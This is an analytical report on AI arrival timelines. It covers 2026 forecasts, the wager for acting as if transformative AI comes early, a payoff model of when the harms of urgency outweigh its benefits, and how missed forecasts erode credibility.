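# How acting on short AI timelines can backfire if AI arrives late

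## Why do some people act as if AI will arrive soon?

In discussions of AI risk, a person's *timelines* are their beliefs about when AI will begin to transform the world. People who work on preventing AI catastrophes disagree about the date by decades. Someone who expects the change in two years will choose different research, a different job and a different tone in public from someone who expects it in twenty. Many people who do this work argue for planning around an early date even if a later one is more likely, because the same effort does more good if AI comes early. Critics reply that acting urgently does harm if AI comes late.

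*Transformative AI* is AI capable enough to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples of AI that would meet this threshold: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals diverged from ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it is reached, since the upheaval would probably disrupt anything that matures later.

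The three examples could happen years apart, and nobody could date any of them to the month. A more precise milestone would be the point at which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. But a forecast of that milestone depends on the last 1% of jobs, which employers might reserve for humans because of legal responsibility, regardless of how dangerous AI is. So the vague threshold is arguably better for planning, as long as people who compare forecasts check that they mean the same thing.

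The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that people with short timelines used to think very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no sign of it in the next 30. Today a forecast of 10 to 20 years counts as long. In this report, short timelines (or early arrival) means transformative AI within about five years of the time of speaking, and long timelines (or late arrival) means more than about ten. Both phrases can describe either what a person believes or what might happen. People can also prepare for an arrival date other than the one they expect, as when someone who expects AI in 2045 spends every working day preparing for 2028.

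### Why a range of dates serves better than one

Ord's main claim is that almost everyone should hold a broad probability distribution over arrival dates. One reason is that well-informed people disagree, so a narrow forecast amounts to a confident bet that peers with other views are wrong. The other is that experts' own distributions turn out to be broad once they draw them. This is true even of Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines who co-wrote AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

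No single year summarises a curve like that. Kokotajlo thought AI was unlikely to arrive by the date of the peak. Quoting the median, which was four years away when Ord wrote, would lead most listeners to imagine a range of about three to five years. They would miss the one-in-ten chance that AI arrives within a year and the one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 25. Ord also worries that if a named year passes without AI arriving, people may dismiss whoever named it.

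Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms and gets a 28% chance that AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% in all later terms. The next term is the most likely, but someone who planned only for that term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

Ord's median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept the median and added that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. He does not think this wide range lets people pick the date they prefer. He gives the example of a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and cannot go on as though it will not.

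### The forecasts in late 2026

The shortest AI timelines became much shorter during 2026. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further shortening. That month, Brendan Halstead's forecasts for the project were a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He set both below the probabilities from the group's model, partly to allow for factors nobody had thought of.

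METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic had given METR's researchers unusually deep access, but outsiders can check little of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material allowed several plausible interpretations.

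Five days later, the AI Futures team revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They estimated from METR's figures that AI had caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. Three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather use by itself than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

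They reached this in several ways. A straight-line projection of the recent pace gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Extending staff's self-reported productivity gains at their current rate gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November, and a later median when the runs must also match a slower pace in May. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on one company's recent record and the self-reports may be too high. The team warns that it published in a hurry and could not determine why its earlier model had been so far off.

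Other readers of the METR report drew conclusions of varying strength. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the updates were in the right direction, but worried that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had also raised his own estimate after a run of scientific results produced with AI.

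Ramez Naam disagreed in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Forecasters often measure AI progress by how long the tasks an AI can complete would take a human. Naam compared the projected lengths with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies, and found that the real research tasks AI can finish are far shorter. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's benchmark results projected. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released comparable detail, while the METR study that influenced the others covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they describe.

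The slowest widely circulated forecasts come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute polled a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) strictly, as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It collected the answers in April and May 2026, months before the METR report.

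| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |
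| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |

The dates in the top and bottom rows differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they answered different questions. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower achievement than AI that outperforms strong professionals in every office job. AI Futures also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so its dates are earlier than they would be if it allowed for a slowdown.

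Recent progress is some evidence against forecasts that AI will arrive late. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. But people who underestimate progress over the next year could still be right that the last steps will take decades.

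### The short-timelines wager

People who accept the top row of that table act as if AI will arrive soon because they expect it to. Others, nearer the middle or the bottom, think early arrival is less likely than not but prepare for it anyway. They do so because of *leverage*, the amount of good a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular time. The *short-timelines wager* is the claim that people should act as if AI will arrive early, even if that is not the most likely case, because their efforts have more leverage if it does.

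Aiming at early arrival is the better bet if its probability, multiplied by how much good the effort would do in that case, exceeds the same product for later arrival. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. If all later dates are lumped together, effort would have to do more than four times as much good in the early case to justify aiming at it. This calculation is crude, because work aimed at one date usually does some good at others.

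Why would leverage be so much higher? Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, sets out four reasons.

The first reason is that AI safety work is more neglected if AI arrives soon. If AI arrives in 2028, most of the people who will have had a chance to work on making it safe are already doing so, and each accounts for a large share of the total effort. If it arrives in 2045, thousands more may have joined, and one person's early contribution matters less. Ord, who does not champion betting on short timelines, accepts this argument. He thinks the extra value of working while the field is small can outweigh the chance that a slow project finishes too late.

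A future in which AI arrives soon is also easier to foresee. For 2028, forecasters can name the probable leading companies, the kind of system they will build and the American president who will be in office. By 2035, a financial crash may have removed today's leading companies and a new technique may have replaced today's language models. Ord notes that language models like today's did not exist nine years before he wrote. Advice can be specific when the companies and the method are known. Delaney gives the extreme case of AI that arrives after a long slump in the field and by a different technical route, where it is hard to say what anyone should be doing now.

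Delaney's next reason, which he calls firefighting, is that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, because people will have done less to prepare. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of arriving later, with a 5% risk. The total risk is 10%, and six of those ten percentage points come from early arrival. Someone whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe would therefore focus first on early arrival. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that it is reasonable to concentrate on rushed, pessimistic scenarios because much of the risk lies in them.

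This reason depends on how high one thinks the risk is. Danger gives people more leverage only if they can still change the outcome, so past a certain level of risk the reason reverses. If early arrival means near-certain disaster whatever anyone does, effort spent on that case is wasted, and it makes more sense to prepare for late arrival, when preparation has a chance to succeed. Delaney lists this as a reason for pessimists to plan for longer timelines.

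The last of the four is option value. As evidence about the pace of AI comes in, people who have prepared for early arrival will have time to change course if AI arrives late, but people who have prepared for 2045 and learn in 2027 that they have a year left will not. Delaney himself notes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years of sequential steps and cannot be rushed at the end.

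Some defenders add that work designed for early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes later, and rarely does much harm in that case. The wager depends on something like this being true, because the sum above leaves out any damage the work might do.

Delaney finds the case for acting on shorter timelines only a bit stronger than the case against. Reasons against include the many junior people in the field who will have more influence later, and the chance that a later American government will be more receptive to AI regulation. He tentatively suggests acting on one's "30th percentile timelines", the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. For Ord that date falls between about 2031 and 2038, which hardly calls for emergency action. For AI Futures it would fall in 2027. Delaney also thinks people should divide the work, with staff at the leading AI companies planning for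 very early arrival and secondary-school pupils for late arrival, even if they all agree on the odds.

Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone warrants, while keeping plenty of effort on later dates. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little. He suspects that the people already working on AI risk may have gone past hedging into betting on early arrival, though he admits he cannot see everything they are working on. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid change far sooner than Ord does, also rejects a plan that assumes the decisive events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

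Acting as if AI will arrive soon could cause four harms if it takes longer. People who warned that AI was imminent may lose the trust of the public and of officials. Their warnings may lead companies and governments to race one another and be less careful. Research and training that take many years may not get done. People who worked as though they had only a year or two may burn out before the time when their work would have mattered.

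## How much harm would it take to defeat the wager?

The four harms defeat the short-timelines wager only if they outweigh the extra good that urgent work does when AI arrives early. How large they would have to be depends mostly on how likely AI is to arrive early, as a table of payoffs shows.

### Two dates and two plans

Suppose someone has a year of work and must use it to prepare for either early or late AI arrival. AI arrives early with probability p and late with probability 1 − p, and the model leaves out dates in between for now. The amount of good the year does depends on both which arrival the person prepares for and when AI arrives, which gives four cases.

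| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Work aimed at early arrival | a = 3 | c − h = 0.3 − h |
| Work aimed at late arrival | b = 0.5 | d = 1 |

The numbers are illustrative. One unit is the good that a year of patient work, aimed at late arrival, does if AI arrives late, so d is 1. If AI arrives early, a year of urgent work does 3 units of good because leverage is higher then. Patient work does only half a unit, since much of it is unfinished when AI comes. Urgent work also keeps some value, c, if AI arrives late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the example of research aimed at short timelines, which builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

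The gap between d and c, 0.7, is the opportunity cost of urgency, and h is any direct harm on top of that. If someone spends a year on an emergency plan that nobody needs, the lost year is an opportunity cost. If they also tell ministers that disaster is eighteen months away, they may lose the ministers' trust, which is a direct harm. Because nobody knows in advance how much damage an action will do, h is an average over the possible outcomes. For example, a warning with a one-in-ten chance of doing 5 units of damage, and no damage otherwise, has an h of 0.5.

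To compare the two plans, decision theorists multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, a procedure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out with coin-tossing examples. Here it gives:

Urgent work: p × a + (1 − p) × (c − h)

Patient work: p × b + (1 − p) × d

Urgent work comes out ahead when p(a − b) is greater than (1 − p)(d − c + h). The left side is what a person gains by having chosen urgency if AI is early, weighted by the chance of that. The right side is what the same choice loses if AI is late. Dividing both sides by 1 − p and solving for h gives the break-even harm, written h*:

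h* = [p / (1 − p)] × (a − b) − (d − c)

The expected benefit of urgent work is the chance that AI arrives early multiplied by the extra good the work does in that case. The wager is worth making if this benefit is greater than the opportunity cost and the direct harm combined.

At a 25% chance of early arrival, the odds are one to three. A third of 2.5 is 0.83, and subtracting 0.7 leaves a break-even harm of about 0.13, so urgent work is the worse bet if it does damage worth more than about 13% of a well-aimed year. At a 50% chance, the odds are even and the break-even harm is 2.5 − 0.7, or 1.8. A year of urgent work would then have to destroy almost two years' worth of well-aimed work to be the worse bet.

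### Why the answer swings with the probability

| Chance of early arrival | Odds | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −0.42 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 6.80 |

A negative number means that the wager loses even if urgency does no harm, because the benefits forgone by not choosing the alternative already exceed the wager's expected gains. With these payoffs, the number is negative at any probability below about 22%.

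The break-even harm changes quickly with the probability of early AI for two reasons. First, odds grow faster than probabilities, so doubling the chance from 25% to 50% triples the odds. Second, at low probabilities the break-even harm is a small difference between two larger numbers (0.83 and 0.70 at 25%), so a modest change in either can reduce it to zero. Raising the probability from 25% to 30% almost triples the break-even harm, and lowering it to 20% makes it negative. The break-even harm is also sensitive to the payoffs at low probabilities. If urgent work were worth 2.6 instead of 3 in the early case, the break-even harm would fall to zero at 25% but would still be 1.4 at 50%.

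So two people can agree on all the harms of urgency and still reach opposite conclusions about the wager. At Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, the wager narrowly loses in this table, even before counting lost credibility or burnout. For a forecaster who puts the chance at two-thirds, the break-even harm is 4.3, and evidence that false alarms reduce public trust somewhat would hardly affect the decision.

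The formula can also be solved for the lowest chance of early arrival that justifies the wager. With these payoffs and no direct harm, that threshold is 22%. If direct harm is 1, enough to cancel a full year of well-aimed patient work, it rises to 40%. A harm of that size is large, but it moves the threshold by less than the gap between well-informed forecasters' estimates. Direct harm therefore matters most to people who put the chance of early arrival between a fifth and a half.

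### Regretful actions

The model assigns a single value of h to all urgent work, but real projects vary widely. A researcher who studies how to monitor next year's models does little damage if AI takes twenty years to arrive, while a law or a publicity campaign might do a lot.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sorted policies along these lines in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, in March 2025. He had begun to worry that powerful AI might arrive at the end of 2026 or in 2027. He had previously advocated "no regret" actions, which are useful whenever AI arrives. His list included independent testing of AI systems, better government monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chip factories and electricity, and more investment in securing the leading AI companies. He thought these would almost certainly fall short if the very short timelines were right. More extreme measures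 might then make sense, but he thought they were likely to be "regretful actions", which people would wish they had not taken if AI came late.

The first of his three examples is a massive increase in security at the leading AI laboratories. It would make theft by hackers or insiders less likely, but it would make life there extremely unpleasant. If AI arrives late, the laboratories put up with this for years, technological progress slows, and they may eventually abandon strict security as too onerous. This backlash could be worse than the slowdown, since it might leave them less secure when powerful AI arrives than if they had tightened security gradually. Security appears on both of Clark's lists, so whether a measure is regretful can depend on how far it is taken.

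Clark's second example is a legal requirement that third parties test AI models before release. In March 2025 companies arranged such tests voluntarily. Clark thought that making them mandatory would severely hamper AI development and could also provoke a backlash. He saw an early sign of that backlash in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which the governor vetoed.

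The third is to warn loudly about a specific misuse of AI, perhaps with a demonstration, to get policymakers' attention. If the misuse does not follow, the person who warned of it looks alarmist, and the audience may be less alert to later risks. The publicity can also give people the idea of trying the misuse. This second harm occurs whether AI arrives early or late, so it lowers a as well as the late payoff. A harm of 0.1 in both columns of the table reduces the break-even figure by 0.1 / (1 − p), which at a 25% chance of early arrival uses up the entire 0.13.

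Whether an action is regretful is a separate question from whether the wager fails. An action is regretful if it leaves the world worse off than doing nothing when AI is late, which in the model means that its direct harm, h, is greater than c, or 0.3. The wager fails when h exceeds the break-even harm, above which patient work is better on average. At a 25% chance of early arrival, an urgent project with a direct harm of 0.2 is not regretful, because it still does a little good if AI is late, but it is a worse bet than patient work. At a 50% chance, a project with a direct harm of 1 leaves the world 0.7 units worse off if AI is late, but it is still the better bet. Whether a regretful action is worth taking therefore depends on p, the chance of early arrival.

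Mandatory testing is an example of an action that can change category as evidence comes in. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for compulsory third-party tests of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. He wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far kept to policies that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell exactly what form the dangers would take, so a law written then might well have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Such a law would do a further kind of direct harm, which shrinks as knowledge improves.

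By the time of the essay, Amodei thought that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He also thought powerful AI was likely if existing trends held for only another year or two, which raises p. Requiring tests of models' hacking ability would now address an existing danger, so it would do some good even if transformative AI took decades. This improves the payoff in the late column, which matters more than the rise in p to anyone who doubts his timelines. Amodei still did not call for harsher rules of the kind that might suit weaponisable nuclear material, because he thought policy should not get ahead of emerging dangers.

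The details of a law can limit the damage it does if AI arrives late. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft built on an earlier Anthropic framework that exempts all but the biggest developers. The framework's rules apply only to companies that train very large models and also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The government could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a rival bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, extendable once by another 30, and would let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

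Nobody can yet measure the cost of a federal mandate because none exists. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out using it for compulsory licensing. After the midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged that voters seemed to want action on AI but that the form it would take was still unclear.

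### A plan that waits for evidence

A third option, besides urgent or patient work, is to prepare strong measures now and use them only if the evidence calls for them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues looked for policies of roughly this type. They were uncertain how much automating AI research would speed progress, so they required each proposal to have low costs or clear benefits even if that automation and its dangers prove unlikely. They also ruled out measures that would handicap the more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

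One of their proposals is for the American government's AI standards centre to write guidelines with "if-then" commitments, which set out in advance how to respond when a model reaches a given level of ability or risk. If AI arrives late, no model will reach that level for years, and the main loss will be the time spent writing the guidelines.

The prepared response adds a third row to the table. Suppose it is worth 2 if AI is early, less than urgent work because it starts later, and 0.8 if AI is late. At a 25% chance of early arrival, it is worth 1.1 on average, compared with 0.875 for patient work and 0.975 for urgent work that does no harm. At 50%, harmless urgent work is still the best option, but its break-even harm drops from 1.8 to 0.5 because it now has to beat the prepared response instead of patient work.

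Preparation works only if somebody notices the trigger and acts in time. Fist and colleagues themselves say that automated research could accelerate progress with little warning, and Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act. If the delay halves the value of the prepared response in the early case, from 2 to 1, the break-even harm at 50% rises back to 1.5. So the case for acting now depends partly on how slow institutions are, as well as on how soon AI will arrive.

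### Harms that land on other people

If a wager on short timelines fails, colleagues of the person who made it may bear most of the loss. If a well-known researcher announces that AI will transform the world by 2028 and it does not, officials may become warier of everyone who works on AI risk, including those who had always predicted 2045.

Suppose early arrival has a 50% chance, so that the break-even harm is 1.8. If AI is late, the researcher expects to lose 0.3 in personal reputation, and the rest of the field would lose 2. The announcement looks clearly worthwhile if the researcher counts only the personal loss. But the total harm is 2.3, which is above the break-even point, so the announcement should not go ahead. Even an unselfish researcher can make this mistake. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe already counts the benefit to everybody, but may never hear that a colleague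 failed to get a meeting five years later because of the announcement.

A second problem arises when many people could take the same action and any one of them can go ahead alone. Suppose ten people could each publish the same alarming demonstration, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each decides separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly choosing to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Whether the demonstration comes out depends on the person who most underestimates the harm. Anyone in this position therefore has reason to ask what the others think before acting, and to treat their hesitation as evidence against publishing.

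The payoffs also depend on what others do. The first few people to prepare for early arrival can take the most valuable tasks. Once half the field has joined them, the next person adds less, and neglected long-term work becomes more valuable. If crowding lowers a from 3 to 2 and raises d from 1 to 1.5, the break-even harm at a 50% chance falls from 1.8 to 0.3. The first few people may still have been right to act urgently. In his Forethought essay, Ord says that uncertainty about dates has even more implications for a community's joint portfolio of work than for any one person's choices, and the crowding effect is one reason to agree with him.

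### Actions that change the date

The standard expected-value calculation assumes that a person's actions don't change the probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states. Betting on heads doesn't affect the coin, but urgent action on AI might affect when AI arrives, for example if warnings spur companies or governments to compete harder.

Simply putting the higher probability into the formula gives an absurd result. The break-even harm rises with p, so an action that hastens AI would seem to justify itself by raising p. This is wrong because the four payoffs measure how much good a year of work does in each case, but leave out how good or bad the case is to begin with.

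The calculation needs another quantity, G, for how much better off the world is if AI arrives late than if it arrives early, before counting anyone's year of work. Raising the chance of early arrival reduces expected value by the size of the increase multiplied by G, less a small correction because the work itself does more good if AI arrives early. If G is 20, an arbitrary figure, an increase of one percentage point reduces expected value by about 0.17. At an initial chance of 25%, harmless urgent work has an advantage of only 0.1 over patient work, so a one-point increase reverses the decision. At 50%, the advantage is 0.9, and reversing the decision would take an increase of slightly more than five points.

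One person's blog post changes the probability by a tiny amount, and G is huge relative to one person's work, so multiplying the two could give almost any result. The effect is easier to estimate for a whole movement, a government or a leading company, whose actions plausibly shift the date by a significant amount.

People also disagree about whether G is positive or negative. Clark counts slower technological progress as a drawback of extreme laboratory security, but people who think society needs more time to prepare would count some of that delay as a benefit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people already alive, and likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, so waiting also does harm. In its models, the best course is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though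 the paper warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. On this view, bringing AI forward might count in favour of acting urgently, and delaying it might count against.

### The comparison with Pascal's wager

The short-timelines wager resembles Blaise Pascal's argument for wagering that God exists. Pascal held that reason can't settle whether God exists, but everyone must live as though God does or does not. If God exists, those who wager on it gain an infinitely happy life. If God does not exist, they lose something finite at most. If p is the probability that God exists, the expected value of wagering for God is infinity times p, plus some finite amount. Wagering against God has a finite value, so wagering for God is better for any p above zero that isn't infinitesimal.

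Pascal imagined an opponent objecting that one may "wager too much". A life of devotion requires sacrifices, and if God does not exist the believer has made them for nothing. Pointing to direct harm in the late-arrival case raises the same objection to the short-timelines wager. Pascal could dismiss it because no finite loss can offset an infinite prize. The short-timelines wager has no infinite prize, so its answer depends on h and varies widely with p.

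A more famous objection concerns other gods. Pascal's table has one column for the Catholic God and one for no such God, but the second column includes many possibilities, among them other religions that also promise infinite rewards. Diderot remarked that "An Imam could reason just as well this way." One later philosopher imagined a separate god for every real number, each of whom likes contemplating that number above all else. Another, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager*, proposed a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Craig Duncan writes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager* that perhaps the most common view among readers of Pascal is that this objection is decisive.

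If AI arrives late, people can be worse off for having bet on early arrival, so late arrival can look like a perverse master. A critic might hope to answer the short-timelines wager with a version of the many-gods reply to Pascal, by naming the opposite possibility and declaring that the two cancel out. The many-gods reply works because the prizes are infinite. Any god with a non-zero probability then offers an infinite expected reward, however small that probability is, so a critic only has to mention a rival god and needs hardly any evidence for it. Even with infinite prizes, some defenders of Pascal propose to break the tie by choosing the most probable god.

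Early and late AI both have substantial probability, and people can roughly estimate the payoffs. So the two plans are equally good only in the rare case that the direct harm exactly matches the break-even figure. To defeat the wager, a critic has to show that the harm exceeds that figure at a probability the other side accepts. But the critic starts from a much better position than the inventor of a perverse master. Nobody has any evidence for such a being, whereas the median dates given by Ord, the surveyed experts and the superforecasters are all late.

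The objection that Pascal's table needs more columns has some force here. "Late" covers everything from AI built by today's companies in 2038 to AI built in 2080 by methods nobody has thought of yet, and the model has no column for arrival in five to ten years. Forethought considers three dates, 2027, 2035 and 2045, and does not find that the earliest and latest simply call for opposite actions. It suggests that people have the most leverage to reduce the risk of an AI takeover if AI arrives within two to ten years, nearer the start of that range for those who can work on the problem immediately and nearer the end for those with money to give. A researcher and a donor with identical forecasts could therefore fill in the table differently.

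AI that arrives in 2045 could cause human extinction, just as earlier AI could, and the main worry about lost credibility or abandoned security is that they would make that later catastrophe harder to prevent. Some advocates of urgency come close to restoring Pascal's infinite prize. They might say that a few embarrassed forecasters and annoyed laboratory staff don't matter compared with extinction. In the model, this makes a so large that no realistic harm could reach the break-even level. But if extinction multiplies a by a million, it multiplies b, c, d and h by something like a million too, so the comparison between the two plans doesn't change. Pascal's critics similarly object that his table should contain more than one infinity. An advocate can still argue that a later catastrophe is less likely or harder to influence now, but that claim needs evidence.

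## What happens to credibility when a forecast of early AI misses?

In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed public statements about the risk of human extinction from AI, and governments promised to look into it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on existential risk, feared this success had come too soon. He thought AI that could threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30.

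Ó hÉigeartaigh described what might follow if he was right. In his scenario, by 2028 AI has delivered many of its promised benefits and some real harms, but nothing close to catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 looks a bit silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the planet's finite resources, came to look to many people. But the most dangerous years are just beginning. Leaders now need to act together, and they are harder to persuade because they remember how foolish people looked last time. He called this crying wolf. He did not think the 2023 campaign was a mistake, because recruiting experts and agreeing on rules might take decades of support.

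One commenter replied that few people would accuse the campaigners of a false alarm. Even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years off, AI would be doing remarkable things by 2033, and the public would sense that more was coming. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that this was "plausible-to-likely" and a strong argument against his worry. Another commenter thought it overwhelmingly likely, because even if research stopped, companies would spend years turning existing AI into assistants, companions and office tools. If that stalled too, the cause would probably be something like a financial crisis, and people would blame the crisis.

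A third reader objected that policy debates do not work this way. In this reader's view, people who enjoy impressive AI and see no disaster will conclude that it is harmless and that the "doomers" slowed down something wonderful. The reader added that if AI does cause visible trouble, the public may turn against it over jobs and misinformation, which could lead to limits on business uses of AI while research on more dangerous systems continues. The second commenter answered that AI would always harm somebody, which would keep the worry alive, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide. The third reader thought this missed the point because most people would see far more of the benefits than of the harms that the campaigners feared.

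Both sides of this exchange expect AI to impress people, but they disagree about what people will conclude from a powerful technology that has not yet hurt them much. Critics of the campaigners can still say that everything turned out fine, even if AI is too impressive for them to say that nothing happened.

### How a range becomes a date

A forecaster publishes a probability distribution, and reporters and readers reduce it to one year. When that year passes without the predicted AI, the audience loses trust in the forecaster, and then in everyone who seemed to share the same concern.

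Forecasts are easily reduced to a single year because a year is simpler to repeat than a probability curve. In his Forethought essay, Ord writes that academics might hope people will take a named year as a median, but that most people take it as the moment they may start complaining that nothing has happened. Company heads add to the problem. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he softened this to "possibly" by then, and almost certainly by 2030. If 2027 passes without such AI, anyone who remembers only the first statement will think he was wrong, three years before the later date he gave.

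Some loss of credibility is fair, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much. Suppose a listener is undecided between Kokotajlo, who gave a 27% chance of expert-level AI by the peak of his distribution in 2028, and a sceptic who gave 2%. If AI has not arrived by then, the listener's confidence in Kokotajlo should fall from 50% to 43%, because Kokotajlo gave that outcome a 73% chance and the sceptic gave it 98%. Now suppose a second listener had heard only that Kokotajlo expected AI by 2028, and took him to be 90% sure. This listener would think Kokotajlo had given the outcome a 10% chance, so their confidence in him would fall from 50% to 9%. Most of the damage in the second case comes from how the forecast reached the listener.

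Distrusting everyone who warns about AI is harder to justify than distrusting the forecaster who missed. If 2028 passes without powerful AI, that is no evidence against someone who warned about 2045. It is also little evidence about whether powerful AI would be dangerous once it arrived.

People can be accused of crying wolf even if none of their forecasts has failed. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at a conference in 2024 that audiences were discounting warnings because AI systems "keep not ending the world". An essayist then asked the public for specific predictions of disaster that had failed, and received none that met her standard. The best-known warnings of 2023 gave no dates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak about the risk, expected in 2023 that AI would be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot fail before 2043.

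### August 2025

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the model to a PhD-level expert in every subject. Many users were disappointed by the release. The model had technical bugs, and the company abruptly withdrew its older models and then brought them back. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, New Scientist took the model as a sign that progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

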